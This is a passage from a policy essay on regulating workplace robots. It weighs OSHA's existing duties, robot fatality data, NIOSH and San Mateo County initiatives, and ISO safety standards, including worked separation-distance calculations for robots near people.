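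In *Perez v. Loren Cook Company* (2015), a 12-pound workpiece had flown out of a lathe and killed the operator. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the guarding rule, section 1910.212(a)(1), did not apply. The hazards named in the rule, such as flying chips and sparks, are routine by-products of machining, and the court declined to extend the rule to a catastrophic failure. On that reasoning, the rule could also exclude a robot that throws or drops a heavy load after a fault, and OSHA would have to prove a violation of the general duty clause instead.

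### Robots that roam or need power to stand

A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it, so a fence works only if the employer closes off the whole route. A scanner that stops the robot when someone comes close is plausibly an electronic safety device under section 1910.212. But the section does not specify how far ahead the scanner must detect people, or whether it must cover a load that sticks out beyond the robot's base. The section also requires employers to anchor machines designed for a fixed location so that they do not move, but that requirement does not address robots designed to move around.

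Lockout is also limited because it works one machine at a time. A technician who kneels in a warehouse aisle to repair one robot can lock that robot out, but the rest of the fleet keeps moving. The fleet's software can mark the aisle as closed, but a software command doesn't isolate energy. A physical barrier would be safer, and the guarding rule or the general duty clause may well require the employer to provide one, but it is not part of the lockout procedure.

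Legged robots are the hardest case, because some of them must keep their motors running to stay upright. If a technician cuts the power to a standing robot that weighs as much as a person, it may fall on the technician. The lockout standard can deal with this when the robot is working normally. It requires an orderly shutdown to avoid creating additional hazards, and a robot that has sat down or hangs from a frame has little height left to fall. But if the robot freezes while standing with a box in its arms, somebody has to approach a powered, faulty machine to attach a sling, and the standard has no good procedure for that.

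The existing rules are weaker still on building sites. Section 1926.300 repeats much of the guarding text for construction, but the lockout standard, section 1910.147, excludes construction work, and construction's own rules on isolating energy are much thinner. OSHA has known for some time that the lockout standard fits robots poorly. It asked for public comment on them in 2019, and J. J. Keller reported that the July 2026 regulatory agenda scheduled a proposed update to the standard for that November.

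### A hazard nobody has met yet

The main objection to relying on existing duties is that the general duty clause covers only recognized hazards, and a hazard no one has yet encountered is hard to call recognized. Suppose two lifting robots on one site have planners from different vendors. Each planner gives way to the other, leaving a pallet of bricks hanging above a walkway for ten minutes until a sling slips. If this has never happened before, the employer can say that neither it nor its industry knew of the danger.

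Those who think existing duties are enough reply that the employer has described the hazard too narrowly. A standoff between two planners may be new, but construction firms have known about loads hanging over walkways for as long as they have used cranes. Most of the ways a robot can kill someone are equally familiar. In 1984, NIOSH warned employers about robots crushing workers, after one pinned a die-casting worker against a steel pole. New software mostly adds new causes of known kinds of accident, and the usual remedies, such as keeping people out from under the load, work whatever the cause.

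However, OSHA cannot describe the hazard as broadly as it likes. In a 1986 case against Pelron, a chemical company, the review commission held that the description must make clear what the employer is expected to control. "Working near robots" would be too vague, while "a failure of two planners to negotiate right of way" would be precise but would name a hazard nobody had recognized. The reply therefore depends on finding a description in between. "Suspended loads stopping over an open walkway" seems to qualify, because the industry is familiar with that hazard and the employer would know what to prevent.

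The best precedent for an unpredictable robot is *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), in which the D.C. appeals court upheld a general duty citation after an orca killed a trainer during close contact. SeaWorld argued that its training and safety protocols had made the work safe. The court found that SeaWorld had recognized the hazard, because its own incident reports and its managers' statements showed they knew the whales were dangerous and could act unpredictably. OSHA did not have to show that anyone had foreseen that particular attack. It also had a remedy, since a barrier or a minimum distance would protect the trainers whatever the whale did. An employer that logs its robot's odd choices, or receives a warning in the manual that the robot's plans may vary, is in much the same position as SeaWorld.

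A contractor might still cite *National Realty* to argue that it need not guard against a planner's strange decisions. The court there said that employers need only prevent preventable hazards, and it excluded conduct so bizarre that a safety expert would not plan for it. But the judges had reckless employees in mind, and a safety expert who knows that a robot makes its own plans would surely allow for some bad ones.

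The objection is stronger about fixing a hazard than about recognizing it. If the only effective fix is a change to the planner's code, the employer usually cannot make it. The employer can slow the robot, confine it or stop using it, and OSHA would have to prove that one of these measures was feasible. OSHA could often prove this for robots near people, but it would be harder where the robot's purpose is to work close to people and any useful restriction would defeat that purpose.

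The objection also matters less in the EU, where the employer's duty extends beyond recognized hazards. In British prosecutions under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the burden of proof on feasibility is reversed, so the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

### Whether employers would know what to do

A duty can apply from the first day, but what it requires may remain unclear for years. The SeaWorld trainer died in 2010, and the appeals court did not rule until 2014. A robot's planning software could go through dozens of versions in that time.

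Business groups have complained about this uncertainty. At a House hearing in 2018, a witness for the US Chamber of Commerce objected that OSHA was using the general duty clause as a substitute for rulemaking. Jordan Barab (2018), a former deputy head of OSHA, was unimpressed, because the Chamber also said that OSHA should not issue standards. But he agrees that the clause gives less guidance, and argued in testimony to Congress that a standard specifies exactly what employers must do.

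OSHA recently came close to the view that existing duties are enough, though in a much simpler case. In July 2025 it proposed to repeal its lighting standard for construction, reasoning that poor lighting and its remedy are both obvious. *OSHA Issues Wave of Rules* (Kapoor, Gad and Baldwin, 2025) notes that OSHA said it could still cite employers under the general duty clause. *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Faces Pushback from Its Own Committee* (Sabitoni, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory committee on construction voted 9–0 against the repeal, and that one member did not want employers left unsure what to do. If contractors, unions and state officials want a written rule for something as simple as lighting, they are unlikely to want less guidance on robots.

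Heat enforcement gives some idea of how the general duty clause performs when no federal standard covers a hazard. Mancomm reports that OSHA carried out about 7,000 heat inspections between April 2022 and December 2024, which led to 1,392 hazard warning letters and 60 general duty citations, or fewer than one citation per hundred inspections. Some of those workplaces were no doubt safe enough, but the rate is low for a well-known danger with cheap remedies. It would be optimistic to expect more from the clause with robots, where the hazards are harder to see and the remedies are harder to specify.

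### OSHA's proposal to narrow the clause

The view also depends on the general duty clause keeping its present scope. On July 1, 2025, OSHA proposed to narrow the clause for what the agency calls inherently risky professional activities. The proposal, *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), adopts the concerns of Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who dissented in the SeaWorld case. He argued that Congress had never meant to let the agency remake sports and entertainment through a vague phrase.

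Under the proposed text, an employer would not have to remove a hazard if three conditions were met. The activity must be integral to the essential function of a "professional or performance-based occupation". It must be impossible to eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity. The employer must also have made reasonable efforts to control the hazard in ways that leave the activity intact. OSHA lists six kinds of work that may qualify, including live entertainment, animal handling, extreme sports and combat simulation training. The list is expressly open-ended, and the key terms are undefined.

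The proposal has moved slowly. The comment period ended on November 1, 2025, according to OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking*, and the July 2026 agenda still had the proposal at the proposed-rule stage. J. J. Keller listed it among the subjects of public hearings that August, but the official schedule in *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (Keeling, 2026) has four hearings, none on the general duty clause.

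Some observers think the change could apply well beyond stadiums and theaters. The law firm Jenner & Block thinks OSHA's reasoning extends to all inherently risky work. Construction Owners' *OSHA Proposal Targets Protections for "Inherently Risky" Jobs* (2026) names construction and manufacturing as possibilities, and Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* mentions emergency response.

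For ordinary robot work, this seems unlikely on the present text. OSHA expects the rule to affect only about 1,500 employees, nearly all of them in entertainment, recreation, teaching or journalism. Its examples of hazards at such employers that would stay under the clause include dangerous machinery and the misuse of forklifts. If a forklift at a theme park is outside the exclusion, a lifting robot in a warehouse should be too. The second condition also makes exclusion unlikely, because a contractor can usually reroute a load, slow the robot or clear the area below without fundamentally altering the job of fitting panels.

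The exclusion could apply where the robot is part of the risky activity, as when a stunt performer fights one on stage or soldiers train against armed ones. A firefighter working beside a robot in a burning building is a harder case. The specific standards on guarding, lockout, falls and cranes would still apply, because the proposal limits only the general duty clause. OSHA's preliminary view is that states with their own programs would not have to adopt the proposal.

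Robot work would nevertheless lose more protection than most work if a later version or a broad reading of the exclusion covered it, because so few specific standards apply to it. In comments that the law firm Mitchell Williams summarized, the American Industrial Hygiene Association asked OSHA to confine the exclusion to artistic or athletic performances that cannot be repeated. That limit would reduce the risk by clearly keeping repetitive work, such as a robot lifting forty panels a day, under the general duty clause.

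## The case for new workplace rules written for robots

Under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove the hazard and the remedy in each case. A standard written for robots would settle both in advance. Before the robot arrived, a contractor could read what the standard required, and nobody would have to argue about whether the industry had recognized the hazard. The argument for such a standard is strongest where robots differ most from the presses and forklifts covered by OSHA's existing rules. Some robots can fall over, many can behave differently after a software update, and those on building sites work in surroundings that change daily.

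### Machines that can fall over

The lockout standard and most robot standards are a poor fit for legged robots that need power to stay upright. In a report on standards for humanoid robots, the engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing.

That assumption matters most in an emergency, because safety rules generally treat a stopped machine as a safe one. Suppose a humanoid is carrying a 15 kg box along a warehouse aisle and a worker steps in front of it. If the protective stop cuts the power, the robot and the box may fall on the worker. If the motors stay on, the robot may have to take another step to keep its balance, possibly toward the worker. A rule for these robots would have to define a safe stop, perhaps as a controlled crouch, and set a clearance, since a robot 1.7 m tall can fall on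 anyone within about that distance.

None of the standards on OSHA's robotics page sets a clearance of this kind. OSHA could still use the general duty clause after a robot fell on someone, because heavy things falling on people are a familiar hazard. But one warehouse might keep people 1 m away and another 3 m, and neither would know in advance whether OSHA would consider its distance sufficient.

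### Updates and changing sites

Existing American rules mostly tie safety checks to events that people can see. California requires a new inspection when equipment brings a new hazard to the workplace, and the crane rules require a competent person to inspect the machine each shift. If a lifting robot receives new planning software on Monday night, the person who examines its hook and brakes on Tuesday morning will find nothing different, even if the robot now carries loads by a shorter route over a walkway. A robot standard could require a test after each software update, before anyone works near the robot again, and a record of which version was running.

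A robot that keeps learning on the job is harder to regulate because its behavior doesn't change on a single date. The employer would have to retest it at intervals, or the manufacturer would have to limit what learning could change.

Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Highlights Emerging Safety Risks of Construction Robotics* (2026) summarizes a NIOSH bulletin from the same year on the added difficulties of using robots on building sites. Several trades may work in overlapping areas, and rough ground, weather, dust and poor light can interfere with a robot's sensors and navigation. NIOSH lists physical dangers such as crushing, unexpected movement and dropped loads, and technical ones including lost communications, faulty sensors, software changes and limits on what a robot can detect. Its researchers recommend dealing with hazards at the design stage, assessing the risks of each task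 before the robot starts work, and making safety programs allow for changes on the site. The advice is sensible, but NIOSH cannot require employers to follow it.

Robot standards offer several ways to protect people nearby. A robot can stop when it detects a person, slow down as the person approaches, limit the force of any contact, or let a person guide it by hand. In the article *Transforming Construction*, Breloff, Earnest and colleagues at NIOSH explain that these methods suit controlled settings such as factories and are more difficult to use on building sites. NIOSH's *Envisioning the Future of Construction* adds that safety on these sites is further complicated because several employers share them and many automated machines may interact there.

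Breloff and colleagues also describe a computer model of a construction robot hitting a worker. NIOSH researchers used a model because testing strikes on people would be unsafe. They simulated one strike that pushes the worker out of position and another that hits the worker's back and bends the worker at the waist. The model includes the robot's speed and joint movements, the worker's height and weight, and the properties of skin and bone at different places on the body. Researchers can use it to estimate how fast the robot can move without an accidental strike causing harm.

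A push from a robot that wouldn't bruise a worker on a factory floor could send someone over an open edge on the fourth floor of a construction site. A force limit based only on pain or injury from the contact itself would not account for such falls, so construction may well need a lower limit.

### What the death records show

The deaths on record mostly involved older kinds of robot. A NIOSH study, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), used restricted files from a national census of fatal work injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the census from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. Layne searched the description of each death for terms such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless", "laser guided" and "exoskeleton", then reviewed the matches by hand to confirm that a robot had been involved. A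 fall while repairing a robot would count, but not a death whose description mentioned robots only as part of the person's usual job.

Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths and mobile ones for seven. According to the descriptions, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power in 32 cases. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Seventeen of those descriptions gave the type of maintenance, and 12 of those 17 workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

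These figures support enforcing the old rules more than writing new ones. Layne concludes that the best way to prevent accidents with traditional industrial robots is to respect the guarded area and to shut down and lock out the power for nonroutine work. OSHA already requires both in general industry. Deaths also rose little. Layne counted seven to nine in every period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Nobody knows how many American workers worked near robots, so these counts can't be turned into a death rate, but they give no sign that robots were becoming deadlier.

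The count provides little information about humanoids or AI planners, because it ends in 2017 and most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots. Investigations of individual accidents provide more about newer machines. NIOSH runs a program that investigates deaths at work and recommends ways to prevent similar ones, and several states run their own versions. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe three cases from Washington State in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

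In 2015, a dock coordinator at a water bottling company heard the alarm of a driverless forklift that had detected an object in its path. He apparently knelt under the raised forks, where the sensor could not detect him, to pull away a piece of plastic. The forklift was designed to resume automatically once the obstruction was gone, unless someone pressed the emergency stop. The forks came down and crushed him. Layne mentions the same accident, so it is presumably one of the 41 deaths.

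The state investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks, which are administrative controls and rank low in the hierarchy of controls. A rule for driverless vehicles could go further by requiring a deliberate restart after an obstruction, or sensors that cover the space under raised forks. This case is the best evidence in the American record for a robot-specific rule, because the forklift killed someone after resuming work as designed.

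The other two cases involved demolition robots, remote-controlled machines that break up concrete. One operator bumped the controller on his waist against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. Another was standing in a tight space when a stabilizing leg came down on his foot. Both men survived. Neither machine was autonomous, so these accidents support rules that keep people out of a mobile machine's reach more than rules about AI.

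### Why the true number is unknown

Layne had to search by keyword because the census has no code only for robots. Its injury codes identify the machine or object that caused the harm, but they group surgical robots with other medical equipment. The robot deaths Layne found were scattered across categories such as product assembly machinery and industrial vehicles, so counting deaths by code alone would miss most of the pattern.

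A keyword search finds only what somebody wrote down. The descriptions in the census became fuller over the years, especially after the Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded the space for them in 2011. The difference between the two halves of Layne's study is large:

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-related deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Deaths with the type of robot recorded | 10 (53%) | 20 (91%) |
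| Deaths with maintenance mentioned | 8 (42%) | 16 (73%) |

The later descriptions were more detailed, so they were more likely to mention maintenance. The work itself probably did not become so much more dangerous. Layne believes the search undercounted the deaths, and notes that searching for terms such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot" might have found more. The size of the undercount is unknown.

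Nonfatal injuries are even harder to count. Schoonover and colleagues report that investigators in Washington look for them by searching the state's injury data for keywords and reading reports from field inspectors. Layne reports that in 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. Such codes would help, but they would not show whether an AI planner had chosen the movement that hurt someone. To show that, injury reports would also have to record how the robot was being controlled and which software it was running.

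The data on mobile robots is too poor for supporters of new rules to show that the robots are hurting many people, or for opponents to show that they are safe.

### The injuries that robots could prevent

The 41 deaths average about three every two years. Falls kill several hundred construction workers in the United States every year. If robots took over enough work at height to prevent one fatal fall in a hundred, they would prevent more deaths each year than the recorded robot accidents caused. This comparison understates the danger from robots, because few of them worked on building sites during Layne's study and wider use would bring more accidents. Even so, falls kill so many more workers than robots do that a rule could do harm if it made robots too expensive and contractors sent people up ladders instead.

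Robots already replace workers in some hazardous inspections. A submersible robot has completed 385 storage tank inspections without anyone needing to enter the tank, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Robotic Inspection System Wins Award for Eliminating Tank Entry Hazards* (2026). The evidence on lifting is less precise. Breloff and colleagues expect robots to reduce musculoskeletal disorders, such as back and shoulder injuries, by taking on repetitive and labor-intensive work, but they give no figure.

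A robot can make one worker safer while creating a new risk for another. A robot that drills ceilings protects the driller, who no longer spends the day on a ladder, but it may endanger the electrician working beside it. Total injuries could fall even as the electrician's risk rose, which is a good reason to write rules that protect people near the robot rather than discourage its use.

Some of the new risks are psychosocial, such as stress. *Robotics and automation safety risks in construction* (2026) reviewed construction robots, sorting them into eight groups and their risks into four categories, and found that mechanical and psychosocial risks dominated across all the technologies. Workers might well find it stressful to share a floor with a machine whose next move is hard to predict. The general duty clause covers only death and serious physical harm, so it would do little about stress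 that caused neither. A new standard could require employers to warn workers of a robot's next movement, for example with lights or lines projected on the floor.

### What NIOSH is asking about humanoids

On November 23, 2026, NIOSH asked the public for advice on its research priorities and on preventive measures for humanoid robots in the workplace. The notice contains eight questions and proposes no rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). Comments are due by February 22, 2027, under docket number CDC-2026-1882 NIOSH-366.

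The questions include:

- which tasks humanoids could do;
- how their safety benefits and risks compare with those of other robots;
- how they might affect workers' trust and workload;
- which hazards deserve the most attention;
- which tests or measures would show how safe they are in realistic working conditions;
- which safety controls and design features should have priority.

NIOSH says humanoid robots may walk, handle objects, operate autonomously and run software that adapts or receives updates. It says experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer the questions these traits raise.

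The most important question for a new standard is probably how to test the robots. A rule requiring a humanoid to be "stable" would mean little without an agreed way to measure stability, such as pushing the robot while it carries a load across a wet floor. Until such tests exist, OSHA could require employers to assess the risk of a fall but would struggle to define an acceptable result.

NIOSH has asked for this kind of advice before. It set up its robotics center in September 2017 and the following May sought comments on research priorities in its *Request for Information about Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018). More than eight years later, it is still gathering basic information about a new type of robot. Any OSHA standard that relied on the answers would be years away.

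### San Mateo County's permits

In August 2026, the Board of Supervisors in San Mateo County, California, told its staff to draft an ordinance requiring permits for humanoid robots in commercial use. According to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026), Ray Mueller, the supervisor who proposed it, argued that humanoids can be unpredictable, get in the way of an evacuation and take service jobs. He was also worried about battery fires.

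By September, the draft covered much more than humanoids. A robot would need a permit if it used cameras or sensors, worked at least partly without human control in areas open to workers or the public, and ran on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The supervisors voted 4–0 to advance the ordinance, but The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) notes that it would apply only in unincorporated areas, those outside any city. The board still had to give final approval, and the ordinance would take effect 30 days later.

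Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026) reports that a business would have to disclose the robot's manufacturer, safety record and recalls, and show that it complied with the applicable rules on batteries, accessibility, privacy and food safety. The business would also have to assess the economic impact and plan for any displaced workers. It would have to offer those workers another job at equal or better pay, give them 60 days' notice and severance, or pay into a retraining fund. A separate fee would support inspections, special equipment and training for emergency crews, because lithium-ion fires can reignite and give off toxic gases.

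This is narrow as a workplace safety measure. The reported terms do not cover how close a robot may come to a person, what it may carry overhead or what should happen after a software update. Oddly, the battery test would also require a permit for a small delivery robot but not for a diesel-powered robot that lifts facade panels over a crew.

The permits could still help with the data problem. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Mueller wanted the permits to track the robots' arrival and help the county judge risks such as fires and lost jobs. A register of permits would show how many robots were in use, the figure missing from Layne's study. If the county also collected injury reports, it could calculate how often each type of robot hurt someone.

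### A standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is doing the most detailed work on humanoid safety. Its draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition applies regardless of shape, so it includes four-legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots as well as humanoids.

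Existing standards were not enough, according to the proposal for ISO 25785-1. ISO says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal service robots does not cover industrial settings. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around. According to ISO's description, another draft standard, for industrial mobile robots in general, also leaves balancing robots to ISO 25785-1.

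In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft, under review by experts before a wider vote by national standards bodies. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2, on using the robot in a particular application, is still to come. Employers will probably need Part 2 most, because the risk from a humanoid depends heavily on whether it is stacking empty boxes in a closed aisle or carrying tools along a scaffold.

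ISO's draft has other gaps in its scope. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A fenced building site should qualify, but the restaurants and shops that first worried Mueller would not. The draft also doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, or the hazards of extreme climates, climbing vertical surfaces and underground use, so it would give limited help to a contractor that sends a legged robot into a tunnel.

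Once published, the standard would be voluntary in the United States, but OSHA could use it as evidence in a general duty case about a robot that fell over, much as it can use R15.06 for robot arms. The standard might therefore close part of the gap that supporters of new rules point to, even if OSHA writes no new rule.

### Whether rules would come too early

The usual objection to writing rules now is that they would freeze an immature technology. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that engineers are at least ten years away from humanoids that can do practical tasks. He said the robots are good at walking and backflips but very poor at motor skills, partly because there is so little data to train them on. If that is right, regulators who set detailed requirements today would be guessing about machines that do not yet exist. OSHA's record shows the danger, since the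 law still holds new driverless forklifts to a design standard from 1969.

Goldberg nevertheless thought it reasonable to start considering legislation. Even robots that aren't yet useful can be dangerous, and Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council told KQED that pilot deployments are already under way in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses. A robot with poor motor skills is more likely to drop what it is carrying, so people working beside these early machines may need protection more than those working beside later ones.

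Supporters can also reply that a rule can protect workers without describing the robot. The forklift rule became outdated because it tied employers to one edition of a design standard. Requirements to keep people out of the space where a robot could fall and to test the robot after an update would make sense for any design. Mueller made a related point about the permits, which are meant to collect information, not to prohibit the technology.

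However, a rule this general leaves some of the uncertainty that a new standard was supposed to remove. An employer told to test a robot after every update would still need to know which test to use and what counts as passing. Regulators could start with duties that don't depend on such tests, such as reporting robot injuries, recording software versions and reassessing risks when the site changes. Limits on how hard a robot may push someone, and requirements for clear space around it in case it falls, should probably wait for better tests.

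Regulators should start at least some work on robot rules before the technology matures, given how slowly OSHA has moved on forklifts. States with their own workplace safety programs, such as California and Washington, could act sooner, and a poor rule in one state would do less damage than a poor federal one.

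## The case for safety controls built into the machine and checked before sale

In this third view, the manufacturer fits a safety-rated control, such as a protective stop, that is simpler than the planning software and can always overrule it, and shows before sale that the control works. A bad plan would then end in a stop instead of an injury, so regulators would not need to trust the planning software or have a good test for it.

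*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one way to protect people near a robot, such as one stacking boxes in a warehouse. A laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field, and the robot runs at full speed while both are empty. When a person enters the warning field, the control slows the robot in proportion to how far they have crossed it, and it stops the robot if they reach the protective field. It does this whatever the planner instructs. If the protective field ends 1.2 m from the robot and the warning field ends at 2.2 m, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.7 m away.

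Engineers grade such controls on two scales, performance levels (PL) and safety integrity levels (SIL), by how rarely they fail dangerously. PL d and SIL 2 both require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, which is about 114 years of running nonstop.

Few planners could match the stop's low failure rate. If a planner makes a dangerous choice once in ten thousand lifts and the robot makes 20 lifts an hour, it will make one about every 500 hours. The stop's failure rate doesn't depend on how often the planner errs, and it stays the same if the vendor replaces the planner overnight. However, that rate covers only faults in the control itself. It doesn't cover cases where the designers allowed too little distance or the scanner can't detect the person.

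### What the 2025 robot standards require

The main rules for these controls are in ISO 10218 and its American version, R15.06. Part 1 is for the manufacturer and covers the robot itself. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with a gripper, sensors and fences for a particular job. The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025) announced the American edition of both parts in September 2025. A third part, for companies that use robot cells, came out by the end of October, according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute.

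*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the ISO standard. The older edition set PL d or SIL 2 as the general requirement for all robots. The new one relaxes this for Class I robots, whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at most 250 mm per second. They need only PL b or SIL 1, which allow up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. All other robots are in Class II and must still meet PL d or SIL 2. Holding up a 6 kg box takes about 59 newtons, so a robot that lifts heavy loads will be in Class II.

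The new edition also describes more functions that could keep a planner within limits. One monitors the robot's speed. Another confines the robot to a space defined in software, and others limit the time or distance it takes to stop. A "monitored standstill" lets the robot stay powered as long as it does not move, so it can resume work quickly when a person leaves.

Manufacturers must also provide a way to verify the safety settings, such as a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the settings that changes if they do. After an update to the planning software, a technician could compare the old and new checksums to confirm that the safety settings had not changed. That would be much easier than testing the new planner. The 2025 edition also requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats, which makes sense for robots that receive their plans over a network.

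### Why the standards no longer mention collaborative robots

Manufacturers have long sold light robot arms as "collaborative robots" that can work beside people without a fence. ISO (2025) does not use the term in Part 2, because only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. An arm that is harmless when it hands someone a box of tissues may be dangerous when it hands over a hot metal bolt.

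This change matters for AI planners because ISO counts the workpieces and the task program as part of the application. The integrator can check a single task if the robot picks up the same box every time, but if a planner writes a new sequence for every job, the integrator has to check limits that cover any sequence the planner might write, such as the heaviest load, the highest speed and the longest reach. An employer that later lets the robot handle heavier or sharper objects under the planner's direction is arguably running an application that nobody has checked.

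The standard fits a warehouse robot cell much better than a building site. Part 2 leaves out the hazards of robots that move around, and it does not apply to multipurpose lifting machines, such as cranes and forklifts, or to equipment that lifts people. A mobile robot with a boom and a hook, like the one lifting a facade panel to the fourth floor, would probably not be covered.

### Force limits and distance limits

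ISO 10218 offers two main ways to protect people who share a space with a moving robot. The first, speed and separation monitoring, uses sensors to track people so that the robot slows or stops before it can touch anyone. The second, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch a person but not hard enough to cause serious harm.

The right force limit depends on the kind of contact and the part of the body. A person pressed against a wall can't move away from a robot arm as someone bumped in open space can, and a push that is harmless to the thigh could injure the face. In the ISO standard, the annex on separation distance is binding, but the annex on contact limits is for information only.

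Force limits suit light, slow robots. A 10 kg arm moving at 250 mm per second has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, while a 120 kg panel moving at 1 m per second has 60 joules, nearly 200 times as much. Padding and lower speeds would help, but a robot probably could not carry such a panel at a useful speed without injuring anyone it hit. A distance limit is the better choice for heavy loads and near open edges, where even a gentle push can be fatal.

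### Working out the protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between person and robot that still lets the robot stop before contact. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose requirements ISO has mostly moved into Part 2. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives it as a sum of six terms:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zr + Zd

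Sh is how far the person moves before the robot stops. Sr is how far the robot moves while the system reacts, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C is a margin for a person reaching toward the robot, and Zr and Zd allow for errors in measuring where the robot and the person are.

Suppose a person and the robot move toward each other, the person at 1.6 m per second and the robot at 1.0 m per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the robot brakes at a constant rate, and the three margins total 0.3 m. The table compares a robot that needs 0.3 seconds to stop with one that carries a heavy load and needs 1 second.

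| Part of the distance | Calculation | Stops in 0.3 s | Stops in 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (Sh) | 1.6 × (0.1 + stopping time) | 0.64 m | 1.76 m |
| Robot's movement before braking (Sr) | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking (Ss) | ½ × 1.0 × stopping time | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| Margins (C + Zr + Zd) | fixed | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance (S) | total | 1.19 m | 2.66 m |

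The heavy load more than doubles the distance, from 1.19 m to 2.66 m. Most of the increase comes from the extra time a person has to walk toward the robot while it brakes. The longer distance also takes up much more floor space, because a circle with the larger radius has about five times the area.

Slowing down greatly reduces the clearance a robot needs. If the heavily loaded robot moves at 0.5 m per second and brakes just as hard, it stops in half a second and needs only about 1.44 m. A planner can therefore be designed to send the robot slowly past people and quickly through empty aisles. If the planner makes an error, the safety-rated control still slows or stops the robot.

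In this example, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required separation distance, so a camera system that took half a second to recognize a person would raise the heavy robot's distance to 3.70 m. Engineers must use validated worst-case reaction times rather than averages in this calculation and allow for hardware faults, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*.

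The control also needs accurate data about the robot's load. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached parts in the space that the robot might sweep through while stopping, so a long panel brings the danger closer to people than the arm alone would. An incorrect weight is also dangerous. If the planner sends the control a weight of 20 kg for a 120 kg panel, the control may allow 1.19 m when the robot needs 2.66 m. To avoid relying on the planner, the control must weigh the load itself or always use the heaviest possible load in its calculations.

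Some evidence suggests that built-in safety controls can work without slowing production much. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that uses machine learning and recalculates its separation distance ten times a second. Protective spheres around the robot's joints and links grow as it speeds up and shrink as it slows down. Monitoring added 11% to total production time compared with running without safety interventions. This figure comes from one robot in a factory, and a robot on a crowded building site would presumably stop more often.

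Humanoids are harder to fit into the formula because their stopping time depends on their balance and where they are in a step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the longest measured stopping time to calculate a distance, which it describes as a worst-case bound, not a certified separation. The sensors and safety controller can meet established grades, but they still depend on uncertified software to stop a humanoid, and the researchers had no validated failure rate for the robot's reaction to a stop signal.

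### What a safe distance leaves out

The formula is meant to prevent contact with a moving robot, but several of the worst hazards at height do not involve such contact. A worker standing directly under a panel 9 m up is much farther from it than 2.66 m, so a control that checked only this distance would let the lift continue. If the gripper failed, the worker would have less than a second and a half to get out of the way. A scanner on the ground could keep people out from under the load, but the protected area would have to follow the load instead of the robot's base.

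A suspended load keeps moving after the hook stops. If a hook moving at 1 m per second stops quickly with a panel on a 5 m line, the panel swings about 0.7 m past the hook. An engineer could add that to the stopping distance, but the basic formula doesn't include it.

The formula also doesn't account for where a person can safely go, which matters near open edges. A worker who sees the robot coming may step back to keep clear, and on a fourth floor with no guardrail that step could be fatal, even if the robot stops exactly as designed.

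It also relies on the assumption that people walk at 1.6 m per second, a figure from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors. Someone running at 3 m per second toward the faster-stopping robot in the example would need 1.75 m, not 1.19 m. No distance helps if the sensor cannot detect the person, as with the worker who knelt under a driverless forklift's raised forks in 2015.

Supporters can reply that a machine may have other safety-rated controls, such as load sensors, brakes that hold when the power fails and software limits that keep it away from an edge. These would deal with some of the gaps, but keeping a load away from people below usually still depends on the planner.

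### What the EU requires of lifting and mobile robots

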